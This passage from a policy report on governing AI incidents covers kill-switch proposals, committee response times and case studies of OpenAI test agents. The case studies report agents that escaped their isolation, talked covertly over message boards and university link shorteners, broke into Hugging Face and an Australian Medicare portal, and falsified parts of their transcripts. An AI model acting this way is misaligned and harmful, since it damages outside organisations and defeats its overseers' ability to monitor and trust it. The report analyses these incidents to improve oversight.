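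Protection from liability may well produce more incident reports, because companies have little reason to volunteer evidence that regulators can use against them. But a promise of protection also removes some of the pressure to prevent incidents, and the reports don't help a university unless someone passes the warning on. The plans announced so far would send notices to the government, not to the institutions affected.

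### California's proposed shutdown power

In the autumn of 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered officials and outside experts to study an emergency shutoff for powerful AI models. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reported that the order did not require companies to install one. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required some developers to be able to fully shut down their models.

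The resulting report, published on 16 November, recommends that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown. Developers would also need verified plans for containing a dangerous model, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could use the shutdown power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

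Under the California proposal, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control of the model to order an emergency shutdown, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every shutdown.

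None of this is law yet. On 23 November, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators were not due back in Sacramento until 7 December.

### Should governments be able to order a stop?

The US government has stopped two AI models without a law designed for the purpose. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most capable models at the time. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. It restored access in stages and redeployed Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites.

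The case illustrates the main objections to giving governments this power. The order affected every user, so a university running an agent on Fable 5 would have lost the agent for more than two weeks even if its own use was harmless. The order may also have been a mistake. Officials pointed to a method of bypassing the models' safeguards, while Anthropic argued that the method was narrow and already known and that nobody had shown any harm. The government's legal authority was also unclear, because it used an export-control order that it never published.

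Yet the same facts are a good argument for a proper law, because the government acted without one, with no published evidence standard and no set conditions for restoring access. Anthropic itself accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent statutory process. California's proposal would address much of the objection about error through its evidence standard and court review, and its preference for the least restrictive measure should reduce the disruption.

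A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get an answer within five days, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Perez notes that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for restarting the system. Perez would have such orders expire unless officials show again that they are necessary. Stop orders also need authentication, since an attacker could otherwise fake one to switch off a benefits service.

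It is less clear who should hold the power. *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* (Arnold and Amdur, 2026) argues that Congress should act rather than the states, because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. There is also a practical case for federal control, since a shutdown order from California could cut off a university in Texas that has no say in California's politics. But Congress has not passed such a law, and an executive order from June assigns AI security tasks to five senior officials without naming a lead.

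In 340 of the 972 incidents where Perez found no stop, someone could already have stopped the system but did not, much as New York's mayor left the MyCity chatbot online. A duty to stop the system would have helped more in such cases than another power to do so. Perez also found that the technical means to stop agents were mostly missing, but this is thin evidence about an office agent, whose access a technician can often revoke. Of the 30 incidents behind that finding, 23 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents.

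For a university or benefits office, a duty like the one in Article 26 would therefore be more useful than a state kill switch. The institution can suspend its own use of a system on fairly weak evidence, because doing so affects only its own service. A government order makes more sense when a model threatens many people at once and its developer cannot or will not contain it. An agent that wrongly closed a few hundred benefits files would not meet California's threshold, however badly it harmed the people who lost their payments.

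## How long does a committee take to act, and how much can an agent do meanwhile?

A committee that meets once a month would take about three weeks, on average, to consider an AI incident, even if someone reported it immediately. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take about 190,000 actions in that time. Both figures are illustrative and come from a simple calculation using meeting schedules, because dated records of AI committees responding to incidents are hard to find.

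### When a matter reaches the committee

The wait for a meeting begins only when someone brings the matter to the committee. In German public agencies, this mostly happens when a project changes, according to *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025). They interviewed six officials from six agencies: three federal, two state and one municipal.

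The officials described seeking approval when they started a project, processed a new kind of data, moved to a new stage of deployment or added a feature. After approval, they generally did not treat oversight as a continuing process. If an agent like the one in the university admissions office began to close files wrongly with no change to the project, nobody would have a routine reason to call the reviewers.

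Reviewers in these agencies work in separate data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility units and have considerable authority, including the right to veto projects. Only one of the six officials mentioned an AI-specific body with formal authority. A data protection officer might therefore be able to block an agent in March but have heard nothing more about it by September.

Officials often described relations between project teams and reviewers as "adversarial", partly because reviewers can send a project through several rounds of changes before they approve it. Some reported "self-censorship", meaning that teams reduced a project's scope before involving the reviewers. This may be good if the team drops a risky feature. But a team that expects an argument also has a reason to disclose as little as possible, and a committee that relies on that team to report faults may learn of them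 late.

Schmitz and colleagues expect agents to make these problems worse, because agents produce far more events than an ordinary software project and consultation between departments is already too burdensome. They would give much of the daily oversight to the departments that use the agents. Separate units could still test systems before launch and audit them occasionally, and some central oversight would remain. But the officials also said that staff outside the digital units had heavy workloads and limited digital skills, so oversight added to their existing duties could easily be neglected.

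Six interviews can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. All six officials had taken a course on AI in the public sector that Schmitz coordinated, so they may have been keener on AI than their colleagues and less patient with reviewers. The researchers warn against applying the results directly to other countries. The interviews mainly covered existing oversight of digital projects, so the conclusions about agents are largely inference. The researchers did not measure how long reviews took.

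A Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) committee on AI in teaching, learning and research training also reported in August that it had heard from many instructors that even small changes to curriculum requirements involved a "time-consuming and burdensome" process (MIT, 2026). The committee urged the bodies through which MIT's faculty govern teaching to create faster routes for experiments, combined with thorough evaluation. It wanted departments to be able to make changes "without fixed, multi-committee, year-long review processes", according to Higher Ed Dive.

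That remark was about the curriculum, so it is not evidence of how long MIT would take to disconnect a faulty agent. The committee's own timetable better shows how long careful advice takes. MIT's leaders appointed the committee in January 2026, it met weekly during the spring, and President Sally Kornbluth released its report on 25 August (Kornbluth, 2026, *AI and education*). This was fast for a university, but the committee still took more than seven months to produce recommendations for MIT's standing faculty committees to consider.

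### The average wait for a meeting

Suppose a committee meets every *M* days, papers are due *k* days before each meeting, and an incident is equally likely to happen at any time.

1. Someone has to submit a paper before the next deadline. Deadlines are *M* days apart, so the wait for the next one is between 0 and *M* days, with an average of *M*/2.
2. The meeting takes place *k* days after the deadline.
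3. The average wait from incident to meeting is therefore *M*/2 + *k*.

When a committee meets every 30 days and requires papers a week ahead, the average wait between an incident and the meeting that can consider it is 15 + 7 = 22 days. The wait can be as short as 7 days, or as long as 37 if the incident happens just after the deadline for papers and misses the next meeting.

An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 8,640 actions a day, or 190,080 over 22 days. If someone could stop the agent within a minute, it would take at most six.

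| Meetings | Papers due | Average wait | Actions in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | No papers | Half a day | 4,320 |
| Every 7 days | 1 day before | 4.5 days | 38,880 |
| Every 30 days | 7 days before | 22 days | 190,080 |
| Every 60 days | 7 days before | 37 days | 319,680 |
| Every 120 days | 7 days before | 67 days | 578,880 |
| Every 180 days | 7 days before | 97 days | 838,080 |

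The 30-, 60- and 120-day rows roughly match the three levels of IT committee at Virginia Tech, and the last row matches the minimum for US federal AI boards under the 2024 rules. The deadlines for papers are assumptions.

The calculation leaves out anything that lets a committee act sooner, such as an emergency meeting, a vote by email or a chair who can act alone. It also leaves out causes of delay, such as an incident that goes unnoticed for days, a meeting that lacks a quorum or members asking for more information. If members deferred a quarter of the matters before them at each meeting, the average wait under the monthly schedule would rise by ten days.

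Holidays lengthen the average wait more than one might expect, because an incident is more likely to fall in a long gap between meetings than in a short one. Kennesaw State's committee meets monthly from August to May, which leaves a gap of about three months in summer. With nine gaps of 30 days and one of 90, the average wait for a deadline is 22.5 days, compared with 15 if the committee met every 30 days all year. If papers were due a week before each meeting, the average time from incident to meeting would be 29.5 days.

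The number of actions is also a poor measure of harm, since many actions are harmless and an agent may run out of work. Suppose the admissions office has 5,000 incomplete files and the agent sends one false letter every ten seconds. If it starts at nine on Friday night, it will have written to every applicant by eleven on Saturday morning. A committee that met after four and a half days would find the same 5,000 letters as one that met after 22 days. Moving from monthly to weekly meetings would therefore do little for these applicants, who need someone to stop the agent on Friday night. Even the Dutch ethics committees that hurried to review pandemic studies took a median of eight days for their own part of the work.

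### How fast the Hugging Face incident moved

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a real example of how much agents can do in a few days. OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work in isolation on a test of hacking skills, got around their controls, communicated without permission and entered other organisations' systems. On the day OpenAI published its technical report, two researchers at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an independent report.

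OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for the test. The first message on the main unauthorised message board appeared on the evening of 8 July. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over 1,000 messages there, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, roughly one every six seconds. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

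Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the intruders, according to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The actions ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, just under four and a half days, at an average of one every 22 seconds. The busiest day had 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which relays Hugging Face's figures.

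The ten-second agent in the calculation above therefore acts at close to the pace recorded at the busiest point of this intrusion. The comparison is loose, because many agents together produced these actions and Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered. Not every action did damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do.

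People took longer to understand what was happening. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 4–8 July | Agents' activity causes an outage; OpenAI opens a security incident and rebuilds the affected service |
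| 8 July | Agents set up message boards again |
| 9–13 July | Period of the intrusion in Hugging Face's records |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI starts an investigation, and staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI's alert came ten days after the first action in Hugging Face's records, and OpenAI needed one more day to link it to the intrusion at Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already acted by then. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reports that the company detected the intrusion and responded to it earlier that week. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that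 Hugging Face had already done so.

A committee that meets monthly would have acted too late to help with containment. If someone had reported the new message boards on 8 July, the average wait of 22 days would have ended on 30 July, 17 days after the last recorded action at Hugging Face. OpenAI's actual delay was mostly in detection, one of the four parts of response time, and was not caused by committee meetings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the break-in.

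The incident is an extreme case. The agents used very capable models with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI had set them hacking tasks, some of which were impossible. An admissions agent with access to a mail server is unlikely to behave like this. Still, it could send letters at a similar pace, and staff who are away until Monday might be no quicker to notice.

### The case for slow review

OpenAI's quick repair in early July is a good argument for also having a slower process. After the outage on 4 July, its security team blocked a known way of gaining extra access, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. This was a reasonable response to the fault they could see, but its leaders did not know about the message board or how significant the agents' communication was, although another team had seen signs of it in late May. The tests resumed, and agents were communicating again by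 8 July.

Even a committee that met monthly could have been useful here. If the team had reported its observations in late May, the longest wait of 37 days would have ended before 8 July. Members from different departments might have asked whether other teams had seen anything similar and whether the tests should continue. But they would have needed the report, and the failure was in internal communication.

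A hasty repair can also destroy evidence. Rebuilding the service cleared the agents' message board, which might have helped the security team understand the outage. Some record evidently survived, since OpenAI later dated the first message to 12 May, but the people repairing the service in July did not have that information.

Even with good access, the independent investigation at OpenAI by Wijk and colleagues took longer than planned. They expected to spend two days there at the end of July but returned twice in August, first to clarify how OpenAI had put the data together and then to work with a fuller set of records. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts of agents' work, so they relied heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts the team evaluated. A full explanation given to a committee within a day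 would have been poor.

The explanation of the agents' motives also changed. Hugging Face believed that they had broken in to steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked, while OpenAI still names the search for solutions online as a primary driver. This difference matters because hiding the answers would do little to deter an agent that is trying to learn about the scoring. According to The Decoder, METR has suggested that narrower initial investigations could establish basic facts sooner, with deeper work on causes to follow. A committee could ask for a short factual report at its first meeting and leave causes for a later one.

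Some harms are invisible in any single case. The MIT committee found that attendance at office hours and participation in online discussions had fallen in less than three years, and it heard anecdotally that fewer students were meeting in study groups. It gathered this evidence through surveys, listening sessions and meetings with other campus groups. The evidence is incomplete, since the main survey had a response rate of only 12 per cent. But monitoring software would probably have missed these changes entirely, because one student asking a chatbot for help instead of a classmate would not set off an alarm.

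Small differences in how a system treats people also take a long time to detect. Suppose the admissions agent wrongly marks files as incomplete for 2 per cent of domestic applicants and 3 per cent of foreign applicants. By a standard statistical calculation, an auditor would need to check about 3,800 files from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The agent might process that many files in a day, but a person would still have to identify the wrong decisions, and many universities would need a whole admissions season to gather enough cases.

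Haste can be unfair to people as well. MIT's committee advised instructors not to rely on software meant to detect AI-written work, partly because it may flag the writing of neurodivergent students or non-native English speakers. MIT's disciplinary committee does not accept a detector's result alone as sufficient evidence. A student accused of cheating needs time to show her drafts and explain how she worked, and a system owner accused of ignoring a fault should have a similar chance to respond.

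These are good reasons to take time to establish causes, patterns and blame, but they don't justify leaving a faulty agent running in the meantime. An investigator can study the admissions agent's records while the agent is off, as long as whoever stops it keeps the records. Stopping it also prevents it from adding more errors to the files the investigator has to check.

### Which decisions suit a meeting

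A decision suits a meeting if discussion is likely to improve it and little harm builds up during the wait. Decisions on whether to adopt an agent, what conditions to set and whether to retire it permanently usually meet this test. So does a review of several minor incidents that might have a common cause. OpenAI could have used such a review in June. Findings of misconduct have to wait for a hearing.

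A committee meeting is rarely the right place to make the first decision to stop an agent. In the admissions case, all the harm happens within 14 hours, and a technician can reverse a mistaken stop on Monday. The same is true of decisions to withdraw an agent's passwords, save its records and warn the people it has written to. A committee's advice on any of these decisions would come too late to be useful.

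The person who makes that first decision will often be unsure whether anything is wrong. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-five chance the agent is faulty. Stopping it is then better on average if a day of harm from a faulty agent is more than four times as bad as losing a day of a sound agent's work. This is probably true if a faulty agent would send false letters to thousands of applicants and stopping a sound one would only briefly delay follow-up requests for documents.

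If both harms build up steadily, a longer wait for the committee to meet increases them in the same proportion, so it doesn't change which is greater, but it does make the wrong choice more harmful. In the admissions case, the agent has sent all its false letters before eleven on Saturday morning, so stopping it on Monday would prevent none of them. The committee is well placed to decide in advance how much harm would justify a stop, and the person on duty can then apply that decision without calling a meeting.

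Restarting an agent falls in between. While the admissions agent is off, clerks can send the letters, so the decision can probably wait for the next meeting. A benefits agent is harder to leave off for 22 days if claimants' payments depend on it. In that case, a few committee members could meet within a day or two and let the agent resume its safer tasks, such as checking documents, while the full committee takes longer to decide whether the agent should ever close files again.

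## What can an institution do about an agent that someone else runs?

An institution can block an outside agent from the institution's systems, but it usually cannot stop the agent itself. The committees described so far oversee AI that their own university or agency chose to use. If a company's agent gets into an institution's website, only the company can halt the agent, and the company may be the only one that knows about the intrusion. In September 2026, Services Australia, a federal agency, learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its websites 83 days earlier.

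### The intrusion into the Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia administers Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme. Its Medicare Statistics Reporting Service was a separate website where researchers could look up aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. It held no individual patient records.

OpenAI was testing an unreleased model that lacked the usual safeguards of its public products. It had asked an agent to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’*. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got around the restrictions on the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. This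 may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Most of what is known about the response comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled them in parliament on 23 November after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. The times below come from Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, and are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

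| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5am | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia mailbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | The agency's security staff see the email |
| 14 September | Staff begin checking whether the flaw is real |
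| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and rate the incident "low" in impact |
| 15 September, 5.26pm | The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) learns of the incident |
| 15 September, 6pm | Services Australia takes the portal offline |
| 17 September | The agency briefs Gallagher's advisers |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |

Other accounts give different dates, some because of the time difference. It was still 18 June in the United States when the agent entered the portal, and many reports use that date. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* puts OpenAI's delay at 84 days, counting from the American date of the intrusion to the Australian date of the email. Using either country's dates for both events gives 83 days. National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access*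 dates the intrusion to 18 July, probably by mistake.

The date OpenAI found out is less certain. TechRadar gives 11 August in one article and both July and mid-August in another. The tabled documents show only that the company had recorded the incident by 12 August, so someone there may have known earlier.

### Where the 88 days went

The portal went offline about 88.5 days after the agent entered it. Services Australia received no warning for the first 83 of those days.

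| Period | Length | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion to OpenAI's internal record | 54 days | OpenAI, or the agency by noticing the intrusion itself |
| Internal record to email | 29 days | OpenAI |
| Email to someone seeing it | 35.5 hours | Services Australia |
| Seeing the email to taking the portal offline | 4 days 4 hours | Services Australia |
| Portal offline to Prime Minister's office informed | About 4 days | Services Australia and the minister's office |

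The agent had probably left long before anyone took the portal offline, and OpenAI told the agency that it had found no sign of continuing access. Taking the portal offline counts as containment because it closed the weakness, so the 88 days mostly measure how long another intruder could have used the same flaw. A quicker reply to the email would have reduced that risk, but it could not have prevented anything the OpenAI agent did.

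OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion through a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it began after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Without that more damaging incident, OpenAI might have found it much later or not at all.

The next 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI attributed them to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. OpenAI could have sent a provisional warning in August and continued its inquiry. A company has some reason to check before it reports a breach, since a false alarm wastes other people's time, but Services Australia confirmed the flaw within two working days of starting to check.

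A stricter disclosure rule might not have helped much either. On 18 September, one of Gallagher's staff passed on a news report that OpenAI's new policy was to publish incidents "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Counted from 12 August, the longer period would have ended on 28 August, nearly two weeks before the email. But a company that decides for itself when an incident is ready can delay the start of the count for as long as it likes.

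OpenAI also chose a poor channel. It used an address meant for members of the public who find security flaws, although it already had direct contacts in the Australian government. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to an official at the federal industry department to give confidential notice that it was opening an Australian office, according to emails the department released under freedom of information (DISR, 2026). The AI Safety Institute is part of the same department. An official there might not have known whom to call at Services Australia, but would probably have recognised that the message was important.

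### The agency's five and a half days

Services Australia's security staff checked the public mailbox in a "daily sweep". The email arrived before dawn on Thursday and nobody noticed it until Friday afternoon, so either Thursday's sweep missed it or the sweeps were more than a day apart. The agency also had a 24-hour security operations centre, but it apparently did not monitor the mailbox.

The weekend accounts for much of the remaining delay. Staff began sorting the report on Friday afternoon, and the next recorded step was on Monday. If work resumed at nine that morning, about 67 of the 100 hours between seeing the email and closing the portal had already passed. Analysts then worked through Monday night. On Tuesday the agency's penetration testers, who attack systems with permission to find weaknesses, helped confirm the flaw. Executives discussed how taking the portal offline would affect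 its users, and agreed to do it as a precaution.

This was quicker than the 22-day average wait for a monthly committee, but slow given the threat that the government itself had described. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that a mandatory security advisory warned agencies in May that advanced AI was cutting the time attackers take to use a flaw after its discovery from days to hours. But that warning applies most directly to flaws that attackers have discovered, and nobody has reported that any attacker did so here.

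The agency could reasonably have closed the portal on Friday, before confirming the flaw. The portal held non-sensitive statistics, so a false alarm would have left some researchers without them for a weekend. Waiting would have been easier to justify if the email had concerned the system that pays Medicare claims. An agency that takes important services offline whenever a stranger emails about a flaw would also be easy to disrupt.

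A 2024 audit found the design of the agency's procedures for managing and responding to security incidents only "partly effective", according to IDM's *ANAO Report finds Cybersecurity shortcomings*. The audit came two years before the intrusion, so it doesn't show how effective the procedures were by September 2026.

### Briefing upwards

Telling ministers did not delay containment. The portal had been offline for two days when Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer (CISO), briefed Gallagher's advisers on 17 September. Colleagues had planned the briefing as part of a "regular catchup". Gallagher asked for an urgent meeting and held it the next day. Her staff told the offices of Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and several other ministers on Saturday 19 September, nine days after OpenAI's email.

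This order of events was sensible for the portal, because a technical team shouldn't need a prime minister's permission to close a statistics website. The delay mattered more for other institutions. The agent had already tried one health body before it reached Services Australia, and OpenAI's models had also interacted with systems in New South Wales and Victoria. Officials later said the interactions at three other bodies appeared normal, but they could not have known that on 15 September.

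The AI Safety Institute, which the government had launched earlier that year, became involved late because the agency treated the incident as an ordinary security breach. On 19 September, someone in Gallagher's office asked McDonald whether he had involved the institute. He replied that he had not, because the initial work had focused on verification, mitigation and searching for further signs of intrusion. The staff member suggested informing the institute on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The institute's head, Kate Conroy, contacted McDonald soon afterwards.

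McDonald's priorities were right for the first day or two, because the institute could not have taken the portal offline. But security staff can find out what an intruder reached without being able to explain why an AI model went there, and that explanation helps people judge whether it could happen again elsewhere. The institute might have helped them ask OpenAI better questions.

The agency waited longer for answers to those questions than for anything else in its response. OpenAI offered a briefing in its first email. ASD helped arrange a call with the company's security team in San Francisco, which took place on 22 September, 12 days after the offer. Gallagher said that until this technical briefing, officials did not clearly understand what the agent had done, National Herald reported.

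McDonald texted the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. There is a good security reason to keep a flaw quiet until someone fixes it, and other government systems might have had the same flaw. But that reason was weaker because the portal was already offline, and silence kept other institutions from checking their own records. Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time, two weeks after the email.

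### The "low impact" rating

Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact on the day it confirmed the flaw. A submission to the minister on 18 September repeated the rating and stated there was no evidence that the agent had accessed, altered or deleted patient records or personal information. It also stated that the breach had no regulatory implications.

The rating was probably right as a measure of the damage. The agent read internal program files and settings, obtained a list of file names and created a small test file. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, described the information as "not particularly sensitive" and said the government had since made it public.

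There was less evidence for the rating than the result suggests, though. On the day of the submission, security staff were still checking their logs for anything the agent had done beyond what OpenAI reported, and the technical briefing was four days away. The first assessment must therefore have relied heavily on the account of OpenAI, whose agent had broken in.

The rating also covered only harm to data, although the case was important because an AI agent had broken into an Australian government system for the first time and the agency had failed to notice. Within five days of hearing about the break-in, Albanese had spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and announced a taskforce. An agency that decides whom to tell based only on the damage will be slow to report the first, mild example of a new problem.

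### What Services Australia controlled

Services Australia had full control of the portal. It could close, repair or retire the website, move the data, search the logs and decide who read the mailbox. Only OpenAI controlled the agent. It chose the model, the task and the safeguards, decided how closely to monitor the agent, and kept the records of its work.

The agency's AI governance did not help with this. Services Australia has an accountable official for AI, who oversees its own high-risk uses of AI and its compliance with government policy, but OpenAI's agent was not one of those uses. No committee at the agency had approved the agent or set conditions for it, and the system owner worked for a company on another continent. Even a committee with full suspension power could have suspended at most the portal, which was not an AI system.

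Closing a website to stop an agent also shuts out the researchers who use the site properly, and the agent may go elsewhere. This agent had come to the Medicare portal after the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's defences kept it out. Those defences protected the institute's own data but did not protect Services Australia.

An agency could ask a developer to halt an agent, and a well-run developer would probably agree if its staff could identify the right one. But the agency first has to know whose agent it is. Hugging Face did not know in July, and Services Australia did not know there had been an intruder. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might not have been discovered without OpenAI's email.

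### OpenAI's admissions

Kwon apologised at a parliamentary inquiry into AI in Sydney on 6 October, saying that the breach should not have happened and that OpenAI's response was "not good enough". Asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, he said staff had thought of the breach as a technical situation and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

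That explanation is plausible, and contacting technical staff first is normal when someone finds a flaw in another organisation's software. But OpenAI's own agent had used the flaw, and a short email about a "security vulnerability" did not make the significance of this obvious to whoever opened it. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for science and technology, said that incident reports must be timely, complete and sent to the right address, and that OpenAI's was not, according to ABC reporting relayed in The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*.

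Kwon said OpenAI would now notify those affected immediately, even before it fully understood an incident. The company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. He also said OpenAI now monitored models in real time during training tests, and that an alarm went off if they used the internet in unintended ways. As evidence, he pointed to a separate hack the week before, which OpenAI had reported to the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

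If that figure is right, it is a large improvement on 83 days, but it comes from one case, which the company itself reported while Australian politicians were watching closely. Even so, real-time monitoring by the developer probably offers more protection than anything an agency can arrange. The developer can see what its agent is doing on every website at once and can halt it, while an agency sees only the traffic to its own site.

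### What the rapid review recommended

The government began a rapid review of its own arrangements on 24 September. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* covered reporting by AI companies, escalation within government, the adequacy of the law and the security of agencies' networks. On 10 November, Albanese published 18 recommendations and accepted all of them.

The third recommendation asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) likewise found no new duty and no start date. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* overstated the result by saying that Australia would require companies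 to report immediately when their models go rogue.

The government will also consider six obligations for AI companies, including safety controls throughout a model's development, prompt notice of incidents and independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. Albanese promised a new AI safety regulator. Officials will consider making it a crime for developers to fail to take reasonable measures to prevent a model from causing harm. Charlton said earlier that the government planned to introduce a bill on AI standards by the end of 2026 and pass it early in 2027.

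OpenAI itself is unlikely to face penalties. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a summary by the news aggregator HeadTopics. The summary also says that companies that report promptly may receive some protection from penalties under the new rules.

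These measures would mostly change what developers do, which makes sense because 83 of the 88 days passed before the agency heard anything. They would not let an agency order a developer to halt an agent. A penalty might encourage OpenAI to monitor its tests better, but an official with an intruder on her network would still have to find the right person at the company and ask them to stop it.

The government published the recommendations without the review's findings or the report itself. Services Australia took part in the review of its own response, along with ASD and the AI Safety Institute. The review needed their staff, who knew the facts best. But without the findings, the public cannot tell whether the reviewers closely examined the unread email and the lost weekend or concentrated on OpenAI's failings. Other agencies also lack a detailed example for testing their own procedures.

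### Link shorteners at two universities

In 2026, OpenAI agents used link shorteners at the University of Toronto and at Vanderbilt University in the United States to pass messages to one another. These tools replace long web addresses with short ones. On 18 September, Sandle (2026) wrote in *Rogue AI agents found using Canadian university web tools to communicate* that researchers had reported agents using the Toronto tool and other outside websites to exchange information beyond their intended limits.

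A university might find this kind of use even harder to notice than a break-in. The agents used the tool to leave messages, not to take the university's data, so students and staff may have lost nothing and had no reason to complain. Any harm would appear wherever the agents used those messages. The only sign might be an unusual number of new links, which someone would notice only by watching a tool that normally needs very little attention.

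A university can switch such a tool off, require a login or limit how many links one visitor can create. A login is probably the best choice for a service meant for staff and students, although it would block outside partners who use it legitimately. None of these measures would stop the agents from communicating if they could find another website that accepts text from strangers. OpenAI was in a much better position to prevent this communication, by controlling what its agents could reach.

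An AI committee is unlikely to list a link shortener among its systems, because the shortener contains no AI and may belong to a web team that set it up years ago. The university's security staff are the natural people to look after it, but they may consider it harmless because it holds nothing confidential.

### What a committee could have changed

A committee at Services Australia could not have controlled OpenAI's agent, but it could have prepared the agency for similar agents. Some measures would have saved much more time than others.

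The first is a contact address that someone monitors at all hours. The 24-hour security centre could have watched the mailbox, saving up to 35 and a half hours. Constant monitoring costs money and public mailboxes attract a lot of junk, so an agency might prefer a separate address that it gives in advance to AI developers and other organisations that report serious flaws. A committee can check the arrangement by having someone send a test report on a Friday evening and timing the reply.

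An escalation list would have helped with the next four days. For a report that an outside agent has entered a system, it might require the following:

1. The duty officer in the security centre acknowledges the report and asks the developer to preserve its records and halt any related agents.
2. The officer contacts the person responsible for the affected system, who decides within a few hours whether to take it offline while staff check the report.
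3. The security team informs ASD and the AI Safety Institute the same day, and asks ASD to warn agencies with similar systems.
4. The CISO tells the minister's office, even if the apparent damage is small.

The third and fourth steps would apply to any credible report of this kind, regardless of its impact rating. That would produce some unnecessary calls, but in September 2026 such events were rare enough to justify a phone call. If agents start probing government websites every day, the agency would need a higher threshold.

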